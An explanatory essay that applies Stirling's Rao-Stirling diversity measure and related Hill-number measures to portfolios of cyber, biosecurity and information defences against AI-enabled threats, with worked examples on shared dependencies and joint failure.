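# Measuring the diversity of defences against AI threats: variety, balance and disparity

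## Why defences with different names can fail together

Analysts of energy and innovation policy use "diversity" to describe a property of a whole collection. A country can own forty power stations and still depend on one gas pipeline, and an engineer who inspected the stations one by one could easily miss that weakness. Andy Stirling, a British scholar of science policy, devised a heuristic for judging such collections by how many kinds of thing they hold, how evenly they are spread over those kinds and how different the kinds are. Planners can try the same heuristic on defences against AI-enabled threats, meaning harms that AI makes possible, or makes cheaper and faster to cause. A government or organisation's portfolio is the set of defences it pays for, with each one's share of the total. These defences come from three families: cyber, biosecurity and information.

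### Three families of defence

Patching, the most routine cyber defence, means fixing software flaws before attackers use them. Since April 2026, when Anthropic introduced its Claude Mythos Preview model, AI systems have found flaws faster than companies and governments can fix them, according to *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026). The year's count of publicly disclosed flaws passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Microsoft fixed 622 in one monthly release, and Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the flaws Mythos had found. Attackers have also sped up. *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) found that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation as well as discovery.

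Intrusion detection is meant to catch attackers who get past other defences. Many detection products compare files with signatures, which are recorded traits of known malicious software. A new signature used to force attackers to rework their software. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its tools, then modified and rebuilt the tools until none of the products detected them.

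As a biosecurity defence, companies that make DNA to order can screen each order for sequences from dangerous pathogens or toxins. AI design tools threaten this check because they can rewrite a protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four screening tools on fragments of AI-rewritten versions of worrying proteins. Two of the tools robustly detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides (the letters of DNA), and upgraded versions of the other two did better than before. Some people may already be looking for AI help with design. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, cites five cases in which users hid their countries while asking Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. It is less clear how many of them meant harm, and the New York Times headline *Anthropic says it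 blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* describes the efforts only as "possible".

Pathogen surveillance works later, once something is circulating. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *U.S. Genomic Surveillance* (2026) describes methods ranging from PCR tests, which look for specific known pathogens, to metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and so might detect an engineered organism. The company Biobot used metagenomic sequencing on wastewater during the 2026 World Cup. Its staff write in *A National Viral Radar for a Global Mass Gathering* (Matus and Harrison, 2026) that PCR "only answers the question you thought to ask". They have a product to sell, but Cooke, at Imperial College London, makes the same case in *Preparing for the unknown*, and analysts at Harvard's Belfer Center judge today's outbreak detection "too reactive for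 AI-enabled biological risk".

Information defences deal with deception at scale. Social media platforms detect coordinated fake accounts by looking for signs that one operator runs many profiles, such as shared devices, synchronised posting or recycled text. Language models make recycled text a less useful clue, because an operator can now give every account its own wording. AI developers also do some of this detection, but they see the requests to their models rather than the accounts. Anthropic lists influence operations as one of seven kinds of misuse that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and includes state propaganda institutions among those responsible.

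Content provenance counters deception by synthetic media that people take for real, by documenting where a picture, recording or text came from. The record can be a signed label attached to the file or a watermark hidden inside it. Jackson (2026) warns in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that watermarks could help but "may be fragile", because open-source AI tools are spreading, and a forger can pick a tool that adds no watermark.

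### What a defence depends on

A dependency is anything a defence needs to work, such as a cloud provider, an AI model, a data feed, a staff pool or a budget line. Few dependencies are apparent from a defence's name. The Center for Health Security (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which wastewater samples from three metropolitan areas contain a respiratory virus that differs by 15% from known influenza strains. An AI scan flags it as new, and the data are ready within 24 hours. Someone must then decide whether it is a contaminated sample, background noise or the start of a pandemic, and what to do about it. Without people who can make that decision, the surveillance system could become "an expensive data generator". Wastewater surveillance therefore depends on samples, sequencing, an AI model and a group of officials who may also be needed in other emergencies.

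Engineers protect a system against the loss of a part through redundancy, which means installing more than one component that can do the same job. A hospital with two generators has redundancy, but if both draw on one fuel tank, the second generator doesn't protect against bad fuel, because both will stop. This is a common-cause failure, in which several components or defences fail from one shared cause. Reliability engineers use a number called the beta factor to estimate what share of failures are common-cause failures.

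The hospital's inventory lists two generators with different names, but a planner who only counts names will not notice that they share dependencies. Generators with different dependencies would have helped.

DNA screening will soon provide a clear example of defences that have different names but can fail together. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a new policy requiring recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from approved suppliers. Each supplier must pass every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screener (a screening service) that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. NIST will also maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for determining them, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a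 security nonprofit. If a university buys from two suppliers that use different screeners, its paperwork will show four names, but both screeners may pass a dangerous sequence that NIST's list omits. NIST's duties are also "subject to the availability of funding", so a shortfall could affect all of them at once. The two suppliers will also share one public list of approved suppliers, which the Department of Health and Human Services will keep, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

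The policy should still make each screener miss less, because NIST will test screeners and attack them to find their weaknesses, whereas until now suppliers have largely vouched for their own screening. But a shared dependency can make every defence fail less often and still raise the odds that when one fails, the others fail with it. Screeners that use a common list can still differ. Horvitz found real differences among four tools facing the same fragments, although all four had recently needed patches against AI-rewritten sequences, which suggests that they once shared a weakness.

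AI itself may be the most widely shared dependency across the three families. An intrusion detector, a tool that interprets pathogen sequences and a system that finds fake accounts could all send their hardest cases to the same commercial model. In *AI in Government*, the blogger prue (2025) argues that buying from different developers helps less than it seems to, because leading models share much of their architecture and training data, so one flaw could appear in several "ostensibly independent" systems. Most of these models also run on Nvidia chips. The argument rests on plausibility rather than a count of actual failures, and its examples are not equally worrying. A flaw in the chips' built-in software could disable many systems at once, while a halt in chip exports would leave the installed ones running.

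Data centres are a plainer case, because one centre may run AI applications for many firms. Jackson points out that the operator may struggle to tell which tenant's system is causing trouble. If the operator can only switch off the whole centre, the other tenants lose service too. He also cites the CrowdStrike incident, in which one firm's error spread through its customers. CrowdStrike sells security software, so the common cause in that case was a defence.

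Attackers also look for shared dependencies. One criminal in Anthropic's case studies breached a single software provider and, through it, extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. The Russian group's malware could freeze security updates on a victim's machine, which would have left any detection product that relied on those updates without new signatures, whatever its brand.

### What counts as joint failure

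Joint failure means that all the defences considered fail in the same period, whatever the causes. Common-cause failure means that two or more defences fail for the same reason. Either can occur without the other. If a surveillance programme loses its funding in the week that a botched patch disables an intrusion detector, the two fail jointly by coincidence. A cloud outage that stops only two of three defences is a common-cause failure but not a joint failure of all three.

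Whether two failures count as joint depends on the length of the period used to measure them. If the period is a year, a two-hour outage of one defence in March and of another in October count as a joint failure, though no attacker could have used both at once. A planner should set the period close to the time needed to repair a failure or to exploit it.

The harm from a joint failure depends on whether the defences are substitutes, meaning that one can do another's job. Some are, at least in part. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and its partners sampled the air for viruses at four US airports and compared the results with travellers' nasal swabs and aircraft wastewater. *Multimodal genomic surveillance for respiratory pathogens at four U.S. international airports* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that, for influenza A, the air results tracked the swabs fairly well (a correlation of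 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement) and the wastewater less well (0.48). It found no significant correlation for the virus that causes COVID-19. If the swab programme closed, air sampling might therefore cover part of the gap for influenza, but these results don't support relying on it for COVID-19.

Defences in one family can almost never substitute for those in another. An intrusion detector cannot find a virus in sewage, and a perfectly patched hospital network does nothing to stop an order for toxin DNA. Where the families do connect, one usually depends on another. For example, a screening service needs its computers secured, and a health agency needs the public to believe that its warnings are genuine. If a cyber, a biosecurity and an information defence fail together, the result is therefore three separate losses at once, rather than the breach of one last barrier with three layers.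 Whether that is any worse than the same three losses spread over time needs to be worked out.

### The same average, a different worst month

If three defences, one from each family, each fail in 10% of months, the expected number of failures per month is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3, whether or not the failures are independent.

Now suppose that the failures are independent, so that the failure of one defence makes the failure of another neither more nor less likely. All three fail together in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of months, or 0.1%. If instead they are perfectly correlated, because all three need something that is down in 10% of months and nothing else ever goes wrong, then all three fail together in 10% of months. Over 1,000 months the two cases average out like this:

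| Months in which | Independent failures | Perfectly correlated failures |
|---|---|---|
| no defence fails | 729 | 900 |
| exactly one fails | 243 | 0 |
| exactly two fail | 27 | 0 |
| all three fail | 1 | 100 |
| Total failures | 300 | 300 |

If defences are substitutes, such as three detectors guarding the same network, an attacker gets through only when all of them miss. Perfect correlation makes a breach a hundred times more likely than if they failed independently, and the second and third detectors add nothing. If the defences are not substitutes, the total is 300 failures with or without correlation. When each failure does a fixed amount of damage, the average damage is also the same, so a planner who cares only about the average can ignore the correlation.

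The damage from each failure often depends on how many others happen at once, though, because the same people have to respond to them all. Suppose a government's response teams can contain only one failure a month. In the independent case, one failure goes uncontained in each of 27 months and two in a single month, for a total of 29. In the correlated case, two go uncontained in each of 100 months, for a total of 200. Almost seven times as many failures go uncontained, although the defences are no less reliable than before. In practice, contractors who are patching a bank's systems cannot also be patching a hospital's, and when Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase, the National Security Agency and Apple all had outages within about a week in November 2026, each needed skilled engineers at about the same time. Hendrix and Faler relay an unconfirmed suggestion that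 hurried patching caused those outages, which would make them a common-cause failure brought on by a defence.

The other reason to care about the bottom of the table is that attackers can wait for defences to fail together, whereas equipment fails regardless of what else is broken. Someone who wants to release a pathogen and flood social media with false reports while officials try to respond needs surveillance and fake-account detection to be down at the same time. If the two fail independently and the attacker relies on luck, that will happen rarely and be hard to predict. When both defences depend on one provider, the attacker only has to watch for that provider to fail, or disable it.

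Correlation matters little when each defence has its own responders with capacity to spare, the harms don't make one another worse, and attackers can't see that a defence is down. It even helps if a single failure in any family would already be a catastrophe, because it lowers the share of months with at least one failure, from 27.1% when failures are independent to 10% when they are perfectly correlated. A planner in that position should spend on making each defence more reliable before worrying about how much the defences share.

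Real portfolios lie somewhere between the two columns, and joint failures may be too rare to show where any time soon. A joint failure with a 0.1% chance each month happens about once in 83 years, far longer than any of these defences has existed in its present form. A planner can already list what each defence depends on and how much money it receives. The open question is whether a diversity score can turn that list into a usable count of the different defences in the portfolio, once shared dependencies count against it.

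## Stirling's three properties and the formula that joins them

In the early 1990s, the main argument for continued government intervention in Britain's electricity industry was that the country needed a diverse supply. In 1994, Stirling objected in *Diversity and ignorance in electricity supply investment* that this argument had no formal basis. Nobody had settled what had to be diverse, or how much performance the country should give up for diversity, which left room for special pleading. The question was urgent because the government was about to review its support for nuclear power.

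To measure diversity, Stirling used the Shannon index from information theory. The index depends only on each option's share of the total, p. An analyst multiplies each share by its natural logarithm, adds up the results and reverses the sign, which gives −Σ p ln p. More options or more even shares give a higher figure. Stirling used the index to estimate how much the government was implicitly willing to pay for diversity. In a pilot exercise, he then used it to look for a supply mix that did well on both diversity and financial performance.

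The Shannon index depends on how the analyst draws up the list of categories. Suppose a country gets half its electricity from coal and half from gas, which gives an index of 0.69. If the analyst lists hard coal and brown coal separately, at a quarter of the supply each, the index rises to 1.04, even though the electricity supply hasn't changed. In *On the Economics and Analysis of Diversity* (1998), Stirling acknowledged that his earlier results depended entirely on a judicious choice of categories, and he proposed a new formula that also took account of how different the categories were. In *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society* (2007), he extended the formula and recommended it for any field in which people talk about diversity.

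### Variety, balance and disparity

Stirling's three properties of diversity are variety, which is the number of kinds, balance, which is how evenly the shares are spread among them, and disparity, which is how different the kinds are from each other. If one property increases and the other two stay the same, diversity increases. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (2025) illustrates this with animals: a community of twenty species is more diverse than one of ten, and three species with 100 animals each are more diverse than three with 150, 100 and 50.

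Before Stirling, most disciplines measured only part of diversity. Ecologists counted species and compared how common each one was. Palaeontologists can seldom tell from fossils how common a species was, so they concentrated on differences in form. Stirling took the word "disparity" from them. Economists who wrote about technological diversity mostly meant variety.

Stirling's examples show how measuring only one property can mislead. A habitat with twenty kinds of beetle has more variety than one with a dozen species of insect, reptile and mammal, but it is less diverse. Similarly, an electricity system that draws equally on lignite, brown coal, oil and gas has four kinds of source, while an equal mix of coal, nuclear and renewable energy has three. The shares are just as even in the fossil-fuel system, but it is less diverse because it lacks disparity. (Lignite is often another name for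 brown coal, so the count of four is doubtful.) Categories can also hide diversity. "Renewable energy", for example, might cover wind, solar, hydro, tidal, biomass and landfill gas.

Disparity alone is not an adequate measure of diversity either. Stirling points out that a measure based only on disparity would give the same result for a market split evenly between four technologies and for one in which a single technology has 99% of sales. In conservation, such a measure would treat the last surviving animal of a rare species as equal to a healthy breeding population.

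Each property is necessary for diversity, and none is sufficient. They also depend on one another. Counting kinds requires first deciding which differences put two things in separate categories, and a kind with no share is not in the collection. Stirling looked for a fourth property and found no good candidate. He considered the system's total size but treated it as a separate matter. Doubling the budget of every defence therefore does not change a portfolio's diversity.

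Reporting the three properties separately can be useful. *Diversity of electricity generation in the United States has increased, not decreased* (Rai, 2018) describes a study that did so for each US state in 1990, 2001 and 2013. Diversity rose nationally, but the combination of variety, balance and disparity differed from state to state, so two states could need different remedies. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) uses the same three properties to test diversity measures. Its benchmark changes one property at a time, for example by increasing the number of categories from 10 to 50 while keeping their shares equal and the distances between them equal.

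### Joining the properties in one score

The formula combines two ingredients, the share of each option (p) and the difference between each pair of options (d). Take any two options in the portfolio and multiply their shares together. The product is large only if both have a substantial share. Multiply it by the difference between the two, from 0 for identical options to 1 for options with nothing in common. Then do the same for every other pair and add up the results:

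D = Σ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ

Here i and j are two different options, and each pair counts once, so a portfolio of n options has (n² − n)/2 pairs. Variety affects the number of pairs, balance affects the products of the shares, and disparity is d.

Stirling gives a case in words that shows how these trade off. A portfolio that relies for 90% of its energy on one of three very different resources might reasonably count as less diverse than an even split between three resources that are less different. To put numbers on it, suppose that the shares in the concentrated portfolio are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and that every pair is wholly different (d = 1). Then

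D = (0.9 × 0.05) + (0.9 × 0.05) + (0.05 × 0.05) = 0.0925.

If each resource in the even portfolio has a share of one third and every pair has d = 0.5, then

D = 3 × (1/3 × 1/3 × 0.5) = 0.167.

The even portfolio scores almost twice as much, which agrees with Stirling's judgement. But its score is d/3, so it falls below the uneven portfolio's 0.0925 if its resources are so similar that d is less than about 0.28. Three kinds of coal in equal shares could easily score less than a system that is 90% coal with a little nuclear and wind.

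D stays below 0.5 however many options a planner adds. When all the options are wholly different, D = (1 − Σp²)/2. (The shares add up to 1, so the square of their sum is also 1, and it equals the sum of the squared shares plus twice the product of each pair of shares.) With equal shares, D is 0.25 for two options, 0.333 for three and 0.45 for ten. A third option adds 0.083 and a tenth adds less than 0.006, so the same small rise in D can reflect a slight change in a small portfolio or a whole new option in a large one.

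The statistician C. R. Rao had already reached essentially the same formula. *Diversity and Dissimilarity Coefficients* (Rao, 1980) defined the diversity of a population as the average difference between two individuals drawn from it at random. Rao's version counts each pair twice, once in each order, so it equals 2D. Stirling learned of this work from a colleague only after a journal had accepted his 2007 paper, and he credited Rao in a note. Researchers now call the measure Rao-Stirling diversity.

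His definition also makes the score easier to interpret, because 2D is the average difference between the defences that two randomly chosen pounds of a defence budget pay for. With shares of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, both pounds go to the same defence 81.5% of the time, and the difference is zero. In the other 18.5% of draws, the defences are wholly different (a difference of 1), so the average is 0.185, or twice 0.0925.

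Nothing in this derivation proves that D is the only correct formula. Stirling called it a "rather obvious intuitive response" to the problem and said that he could not derive it uniquely from first principles. One consequence of working with pairs is especially relevant to joint failure. Suppose that three equally funded defences have two dependencies each, and that every pair has one dependency in common. There are two ways to arrange this:

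- All three use the same cloud provider, and each also has a staff pool of its own. One cloud outage stops all three.
- The intrusion detector and the DNA screener share a cloud provider, the screener and the fake-account detector share a staff pool, and the two detectors share a data feed. Any one loss stops two defences, and it takes two losses to stop all three.

In both arrangements, each pair of defences has three dependencies in total and shares one of them, so an assessor might set d at 2/3 for every pair. D is then 0.222 for both, although the first arrangement is much more exposed to a single failure. A planner who wants to know whether one event could stop every defence has to look at the list of dependencies as well as the score.

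### Changing the weights

There is no single right answer to how much variety, balance and disparity should each matter. Stirling therefore gave a more general formula, in which an analyst can raise the two ingredients to different powers:

Δ = Σ (dᵢⱼ)^α (pᵢ pⱼ)^β

Raising a positive number to the power 0 gives 1, which removes that ingredient from the sum, while a power of 1 leaves it unchanged. Setting α and β to 0 or 1 gives four variants, which Stirling links to variety, balance, disparity and diversity as a whole. The table gives their values for the two portfolios from his 90% case.

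| α | β | Property | What the analyst adds up for each pair | Shares of 90%, 5% and 5%, d = 1 | Equal shares, d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Variety | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | Balance | pᵢ pⱼ | 0.0925 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0 | Disparity | dᵢⱼ | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | Diversity | dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ | 0.0925 | 0.167 |

Someone who looked only at variety would call the portfolios equal, and someone who looked only at disparity would prefer the one that is 90% dependent on a single resource.

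The labels are not quite exact, though. The variety variant counts pairs rather than kinds, so it goes from 3 to 45 when a portfolio grows from three options to ten. The balance and disparity variants also rise as options are added, which is why Stirling describes them more exactly as "balance-weighted variety" and "disparity-weighted variety". An analyst who wants to know how even the shares are, regardless of the number of options, needs a different measure.

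Values of α between 0 and 1 give intermediate weightings. At α = 0.5, for instance, a difference of 0.25 counts as 0.5 and a difference of 0.81 counts as 0.9. Small differences then count for more relative to large ones, and the result depends more on variety and balance.

The exponent β is unrelated to the beta factor in reliability engineering, which has the same symbol. The beta factor describes how equipment fails, so engineers can get its value wrong, whereas an analyst chooses the exponent to suit a purpose.

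### What the ten criteria protect against

Stirling judged his formula against ten criteria, several of which he adapted from earlier work in ecology and economics. Two of them require the score to be zero when a portfolio has no diversity, either because it contains only one kind of option or because its many kinds are all effectively identical.

Three more criteria require the score to reflect each property. The score must rise with variety when the options are equally different and have equal shares. It must rise with balance when variety and disparity stay the same, and with disparity when variety and balance stay the same. Stirling says that D meets all three criteria, but it can fail the balance criterion when some pairs of options differ more than others. Rival formulas, such as the one in Leydesdorff (2018), *Diversity and interdisciplinarity*, measure balance separately.

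Another criterion is that the score should not depend on how an analyst divides the same things into categories. Stirling had found that arbitrary categories were a weakness in his own use of the Shannon index.

Three criteria keep the analyst's judgements visible. The formula must work with any view of which differences matter, show how much weight each property gets, and be no more complicated than it needs to be to meet the other requirements. Stirling admits that simplicity is a matter of opinion, but a simple formula lets an official who disagrees with a D score find the pair of defences responsible and dispute one number.

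The tenth criterion is that people must be able to weigh diversity against other things they care about, such as cost and performance. D has no term for how well a defence works, so three wholly different defences with equal budgets score 0.333 whether they are excellent or never stop an attack. Stirling says diversity is rarely a "free lunch", because diversifying on purpose means choosing options that look worse on other grounds, and he built a larger formula for weighing diversity against those other concerns.

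### Why relabelling doesn't raise the score

The protection against arbitrary categories is the most important of these for defences that differ only in name, and it follows from a few lines of algebra.

Take one option with share s, and call its difference from any other option dⱼ. Its pairs contribute s × Σ dⱼpⱼ to the score. Now suppose that a planner lists it as two options, A and B, with shares a and b that add up to s. Only the labels have changed, so A and B are identical and the difference between them is 0. Each also differs from every other option by exactly as much as the original did. The new contribution is

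(a × Σ dⱼpⱼ) + (b × Σ dⱼpⱼ) + (0 × a × b) = (a + b) × Σ dⱼpⱼ = s × Σ dⱼpⱼ.

That equals the earlier value, and none of the other pairs has changed, so D stays the same. The planner can split A or B any number of times without changing D.

If coal and gas differ by 0.6, the country with half coal and half gas has a D of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.15. Splitting coal into two identical halves raises the Shannon index by half but leaves D at 0.15, because the two coal-gas pairs contribute 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.075 each.

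Real categories are more often similar than identical. Leinster and Cobbold, who developed a related family of measures for ecology, give an example in *Measuring diversity*. Three wholly different species make up 10%, 30% and 60% of a community, and biologists then decide that the most common is really two species of equal size. D is 0.27 before the change. If the biologists treat the two new species as wholly different from each other, D rises to 0.36. If they set the difference between the two at 0.1, D rises only to 0.279. A small correction to the list therefore changes the score only slightly, as it should.

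It is therefore safer to start with a long list of defences. Splitting a category into defences that turn out to be identical doesn't change the diversity score, because d between them is zero, but grouping different defences together leaves their differences out of the score.

The algebra works for the general formula only when β is 1 and α is above 0. With β at 0.5, for instance, splitting an option into equal halves raises the contribution from its pairs with other options by 41%. With α at 0, the two identical halves count as a pair of different things. An analyst who adjusts β to give balance less weight therefore loses the protection against relabelling.

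The more serious limit is that somebody has to choose d. For example, the university's two DNA suppliers use different screeners but the same NIST list. Suppose each supplier gets 20% of the university's biosecurity budget. If the assessor sets the difference between them at 0, the pair adds nothing to D. If a salesperson persuades the assessor to set it at 0.8 because the companies and their software are different, the pair adds 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032, although the screeners still share any gaps in the list. Planners can therefore raise their score by exaggerating differences, even though the formula stops them from raising it by inventing names.

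### Why it is a heuristic

In 1998 Stirling called his formula an "integrated multicriteria diversity index". By 2007 he was calling it a heuristic, and *Multicriteria diversity analysis* (Stirling, 2010), which returned to the subject of energy, kept that term. An index, as he uses the word, is supposed to measure diversity objectively. A heuristic can also be numerical, but it is meant to show how the answer changes with the assumptions.

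The assumptions enter mainly through d. To calculate d, an assessor chooses the attributes that matter, such as the fuel a power station burns or the route the fuel takes, and decides how much to weight each. Each option's ratings become its coordinates in a space with one dimension per attribute, and d is the straight-line distance between two options, rescaled if necessary to run from 0 to 1. Two competent assessors can disagree at every step except the arithmetic. Coal and gas are different fuels, but an assessor worried about a blockade will place them close together if both arrive through the same port.

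In biology too, two groups of researchers can disagree about how diverse something is without either making a mistake. Leinster and Cobbold describe strains of a malaria parasite that look almost identical if researchers compare whole genomes. Researchers who care about how the immune system recognises the parasite would compare only the relevant stretch of DNA, and would find much more diversity.

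Leaving d out amounts to setting it at 1 for every pair, which is also a judgement and usually a bad one. Leinster and Cobbold illustrate the effect with counts of six butterfly species in the canopy and the understorey of an Ecuadorian rainforest. With d at 1 for every pair of species, D is 0.364 for the canopy and 0.344 for the understorey. But most of the canopy butterflies belong to three species of one genus. If d is 0.5 for species in the same genus, D falls to 0.294 for the canopy and only to 0.324 for the understorey, which makes the understorey more diverse.

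Leinster and Cobbold say that they chose 0.5 arbitrarily, but the comparison is useful because anyone can try other values. The understorey ranks higher than the canopy whenever the difference within a genus is below about 0.8, and the ranking reverses above that. Biologists who can't agree on the exact figure may still agree that it is less than 0.8, which is enough to settle the ranking. Stirling had this kind of use in mind.

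Stirling also replied to critics who find this approach too subjective that anyone who compares options has to choose criteria and decide how much each one matters, and that choosing the attributes for d is no different in principle. That seems right, but it shows only that scoring diversity is as respectable as other kinds of appraisal. A planner who wants to prevent joint failures also needs a d that tracks them. Some choices of d may do this well and others not at all, and only evidence about failures can show which ones do.

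Until there is such evidence, the best a planner can do is compare portfolios under several perspectives. Suppose one portfolio splits its money equally between an intrusion detector and a fake-account detector, which both rely on the same commercial AI model. Another splits its money equally between that intrusion detector and one that matches signatures without AI. An assessor who asks what each defence protects might set d at 0.9 for the first portfolio and 0.2 for the second, giving scores of 0.225 and 0.05. An assessor who asks what each defence depends on might choose 0.2 and 0.7, giving 0.05 and 0.175.

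The assessors' disagreement about d matters because it leads them to prefer different portfolios. Averaging would only hide the disagreement, and it puts the two detectors that share an AI model ahead, by 0.1375 to 0.1125, although a failure of that model would stop both.

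## Other formulas for the same three properties

A planner who can't find a convincing d could go back to formulas that need only the shares, such as the Shannon index, −Σ p ln p. Ecologists also use the Simpson index, Σp², which economists call the Herfindahl-Hirschman index and use to measure how concentrated an industry is. Σp² is the chance that two randomly chosen pounds of a defence budget pay for the same defence. It falls as diversity rises, so analysts often report 1 − Σp² instead, which equals 2D when d is 1 for every pair.

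Both indices combine variety and balance but leave out disparity. Three virus scanners that run on one AI model get the same score as a virus scanner, a DNA screener and a fake-account detector, provided funding is split equally within each set. The indices still work well for the narrower task of checking whether one defence gets too much of the money.

### Hill numbers and the effective number

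Neither index has a scale that is easy to read. If a planner goes from two equally funded defences to four, 1 − Σp² rises from 0.5 to 0.75, which looks like a gain of half rather than a doubling. Rousseau (2018), in *A new method for diversity measurement*, points out that it makes no sense to report a 40% rise in diversity on the strength of either index. In 1973 the ecologist M. O. Hill had published a family of measures that do allow such statements:

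(Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

The analyst chooses q, which sets how much small shares count. If n defences have equal shares, the result is n for every q. If the shares are unequal, the result is an effective number, meaning the number of equally funded defences that would be just as diverse. For shares of 90%, 5% and 5%, the Hill number is 3 at q = 0, where the formula counts the defences, 1.48 at q = 1, 1.23 at q = 2 and 1.11 when q is infinite, where only the largest share matters. At q = 1 the exponent would require dividing by zero, so the formula's limit is used, which is the exponential of the Shannon index. At q = 2 the formula is 1/Σp². A pilot project with 1% of the budget therefore counts as a whole defence at q = 0 but hardly at all when q is large.

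Hill numbers still leave out disparity. Leinster and Cobbold added it in 2012, using similarity, z = 1 − d. For each defence, the analyst first works out Σⱼ zᵢⱼpⱼ, its average similarity to whatever a random pound pays for. Leinster and Meckes (2015), in *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond*, call this the defence's "ordinariness". The analyst then averages ordinariness over the whole budget and takes the reciprocal:

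(Σᵢ pᵢ (Σⱼ zᵢⱼpⱼ)^(q−1))^(1/(1−q))

Here q decides which kind of average to use. At q = 2 it is the everyday arithmetic mean, and mean ordinariness is 1 − 2D, so the effective number is

1/(1 − 2D).

This conversion never changes which of two portfolios ranks higher, but it spreads out the scores that crowd just below 0.5. Three wholly different, equally funded defences have a D of 0.333 and an effective number of 3, while ten have a D of 0.45 and an effective number of 10. The portfolio with 90% in one resource has a D of 0.0925 and an effective number of 1.23, and the more even portfolio has a D of 0.167 and an effective number of 1.5.

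Researchers have used the measure to study microbes, alpine plants and, as Leinster and Meckes note, computer network security. *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026) applies it to the places that appear in the output of AI image generators. The paper wrongly states that the Hill number is always smaller than the similarity-sensitive version, when taking similarity into account can only lower the measured diversity or leave it unchanged.

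### A third defence that lowers the score

Suppose two intrusion detectors guard the same network. The first depends on cloud provider 1 and staff pool 1, and the second on cloud provider 2 and staff pool 2. They share no dependencies and each gets half the budget, so D is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25 and the effective number is 2.

The planner then gets new money for a third detector, which runs on cloud provider 1 and uses staff pool 2. It shares half its dependencies with each of the others, so an assessor sets d at 0.5 for both new pairs. All three detectors now have equal shares, and

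D = 1/9 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.222.

The effective number has fallen from 2 to 1.8, but the third detector can't make joint failure more likely, because the first two work as before and all three fail together only when those two both fail. Here it makes joint failure less likely. If each of the four dependencies is down in 10% of months, independently of the rest, and a detector fails whenever either of its dependencies is down, then the first two detectors fail together in 3.61% of months. In 0.81% of months (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9), those two fail because staff pool 1 and cloud provider 2 are down, but the third keeps working because its own dependencies are up. All three therefore fail together in 2.8% of months.

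D falls because it measures the average difference between two pounds of spending chosen at random, and the new detector is only moderately different from the others. Stirling's variety criterion doesn't rule this out, since it applies only when all the options are equally different from one another.

Changing the shares doesn't help either. If the third detector gets a share s and the other two split the rest equally, then

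D = (1 − s)²/4 + 0.5 × s(1 − s) = (1 − s²)/4.

This is highest when s is 0, so a planner who wanted to maximise D would not buy the third detector. Leinster and Meckes proved that this kind of result does not depend on q, because one set of shares gives the greatest diversity at every q. They also showed that this set can leave out a species entirely. With equal shares, the effective number in this example is 1.83 at q = 0 and 1.5 when q is infinite, both below 2.

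D also fails Stirling's balance criterion in this example. With shares of 45%, 45% and 10%, D is 0.2475. Equal shares of the same three detectors are more balanced but give a lower D, 0.222. Rousseau (2018) had already shown in *The repeat rate* that D can fail in this way. D is certain to rise with balance only when every pair of detectors is equally different.

Rousseau later called the failure "perfectly natural", and an example from Leinster and Meckes shows why. A pond has one species of newt and two very similar species of frog. Equal shares would make it two-thirds frog, so they expect the most diverse mix to be closer to a quarter for each frog species and half for the newt. Moving from that mix to equal thirds makes the three shares more even, so the balance criterion requires a higher score. But if the frogs are practically identical, a biologist might list them as one species.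 The pond then goes from half frogs to two-thirds frogs, which is less even, so the same criterion requires a lower score. No formula can always rise with balance and also give the same score whether the frogs are counted as one species or two.

When defences may differ only in name, protection against relabelling is the better of the two to keep. This is a good reason to use D as a measure of diversity, but not a reason for a planner to turn down the third detector.

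The fall in D also depends on how the assessor calculates d. The first and third detectors have three dependencies between them and share one. Dividing the one they share by the two that each detector has gives a similarity of 1/2. Dividing it by all three gives the Jaccard similarity, 1/3, so d is 2/3. Adding the third detector then raises D to 0.259 with equal shares, although shares of 40%, 40% and 20% would give a higher D of 0.267. In this example, with equal shares, D falls whenever d for the two new pairs is below 0.625. Both ways of calculating d are reasonable, so a planner shouldn't read much into a small rise or fall in D after a purchase.

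### Leydesdorff's objection and his alternative

D multiplies d by the product of two shares. Loet Leydesdorff, who studied science through its citations and patents, objected that "two factors cannot cover three concepts". The product of the shares measures both variety and balance, so an analyst who sees D rise can't tell which of them improved. Stirling had discussed this problem in 1998 and concluded that the Shannon index combines variety and balance better than the Simpson index does, but the formula he settled on extends Simpson.

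Leydesdorff proposed measuring each property separately and multiplying the results. In the corrected form that Leydesdorff, Wagner and Bornmann (2018), in *Interdisciplinarity as Diversity in Citation Patterns among Journals*, adopted, the formula is

DIV = (n/N) × (1 − Gini) × mean d.

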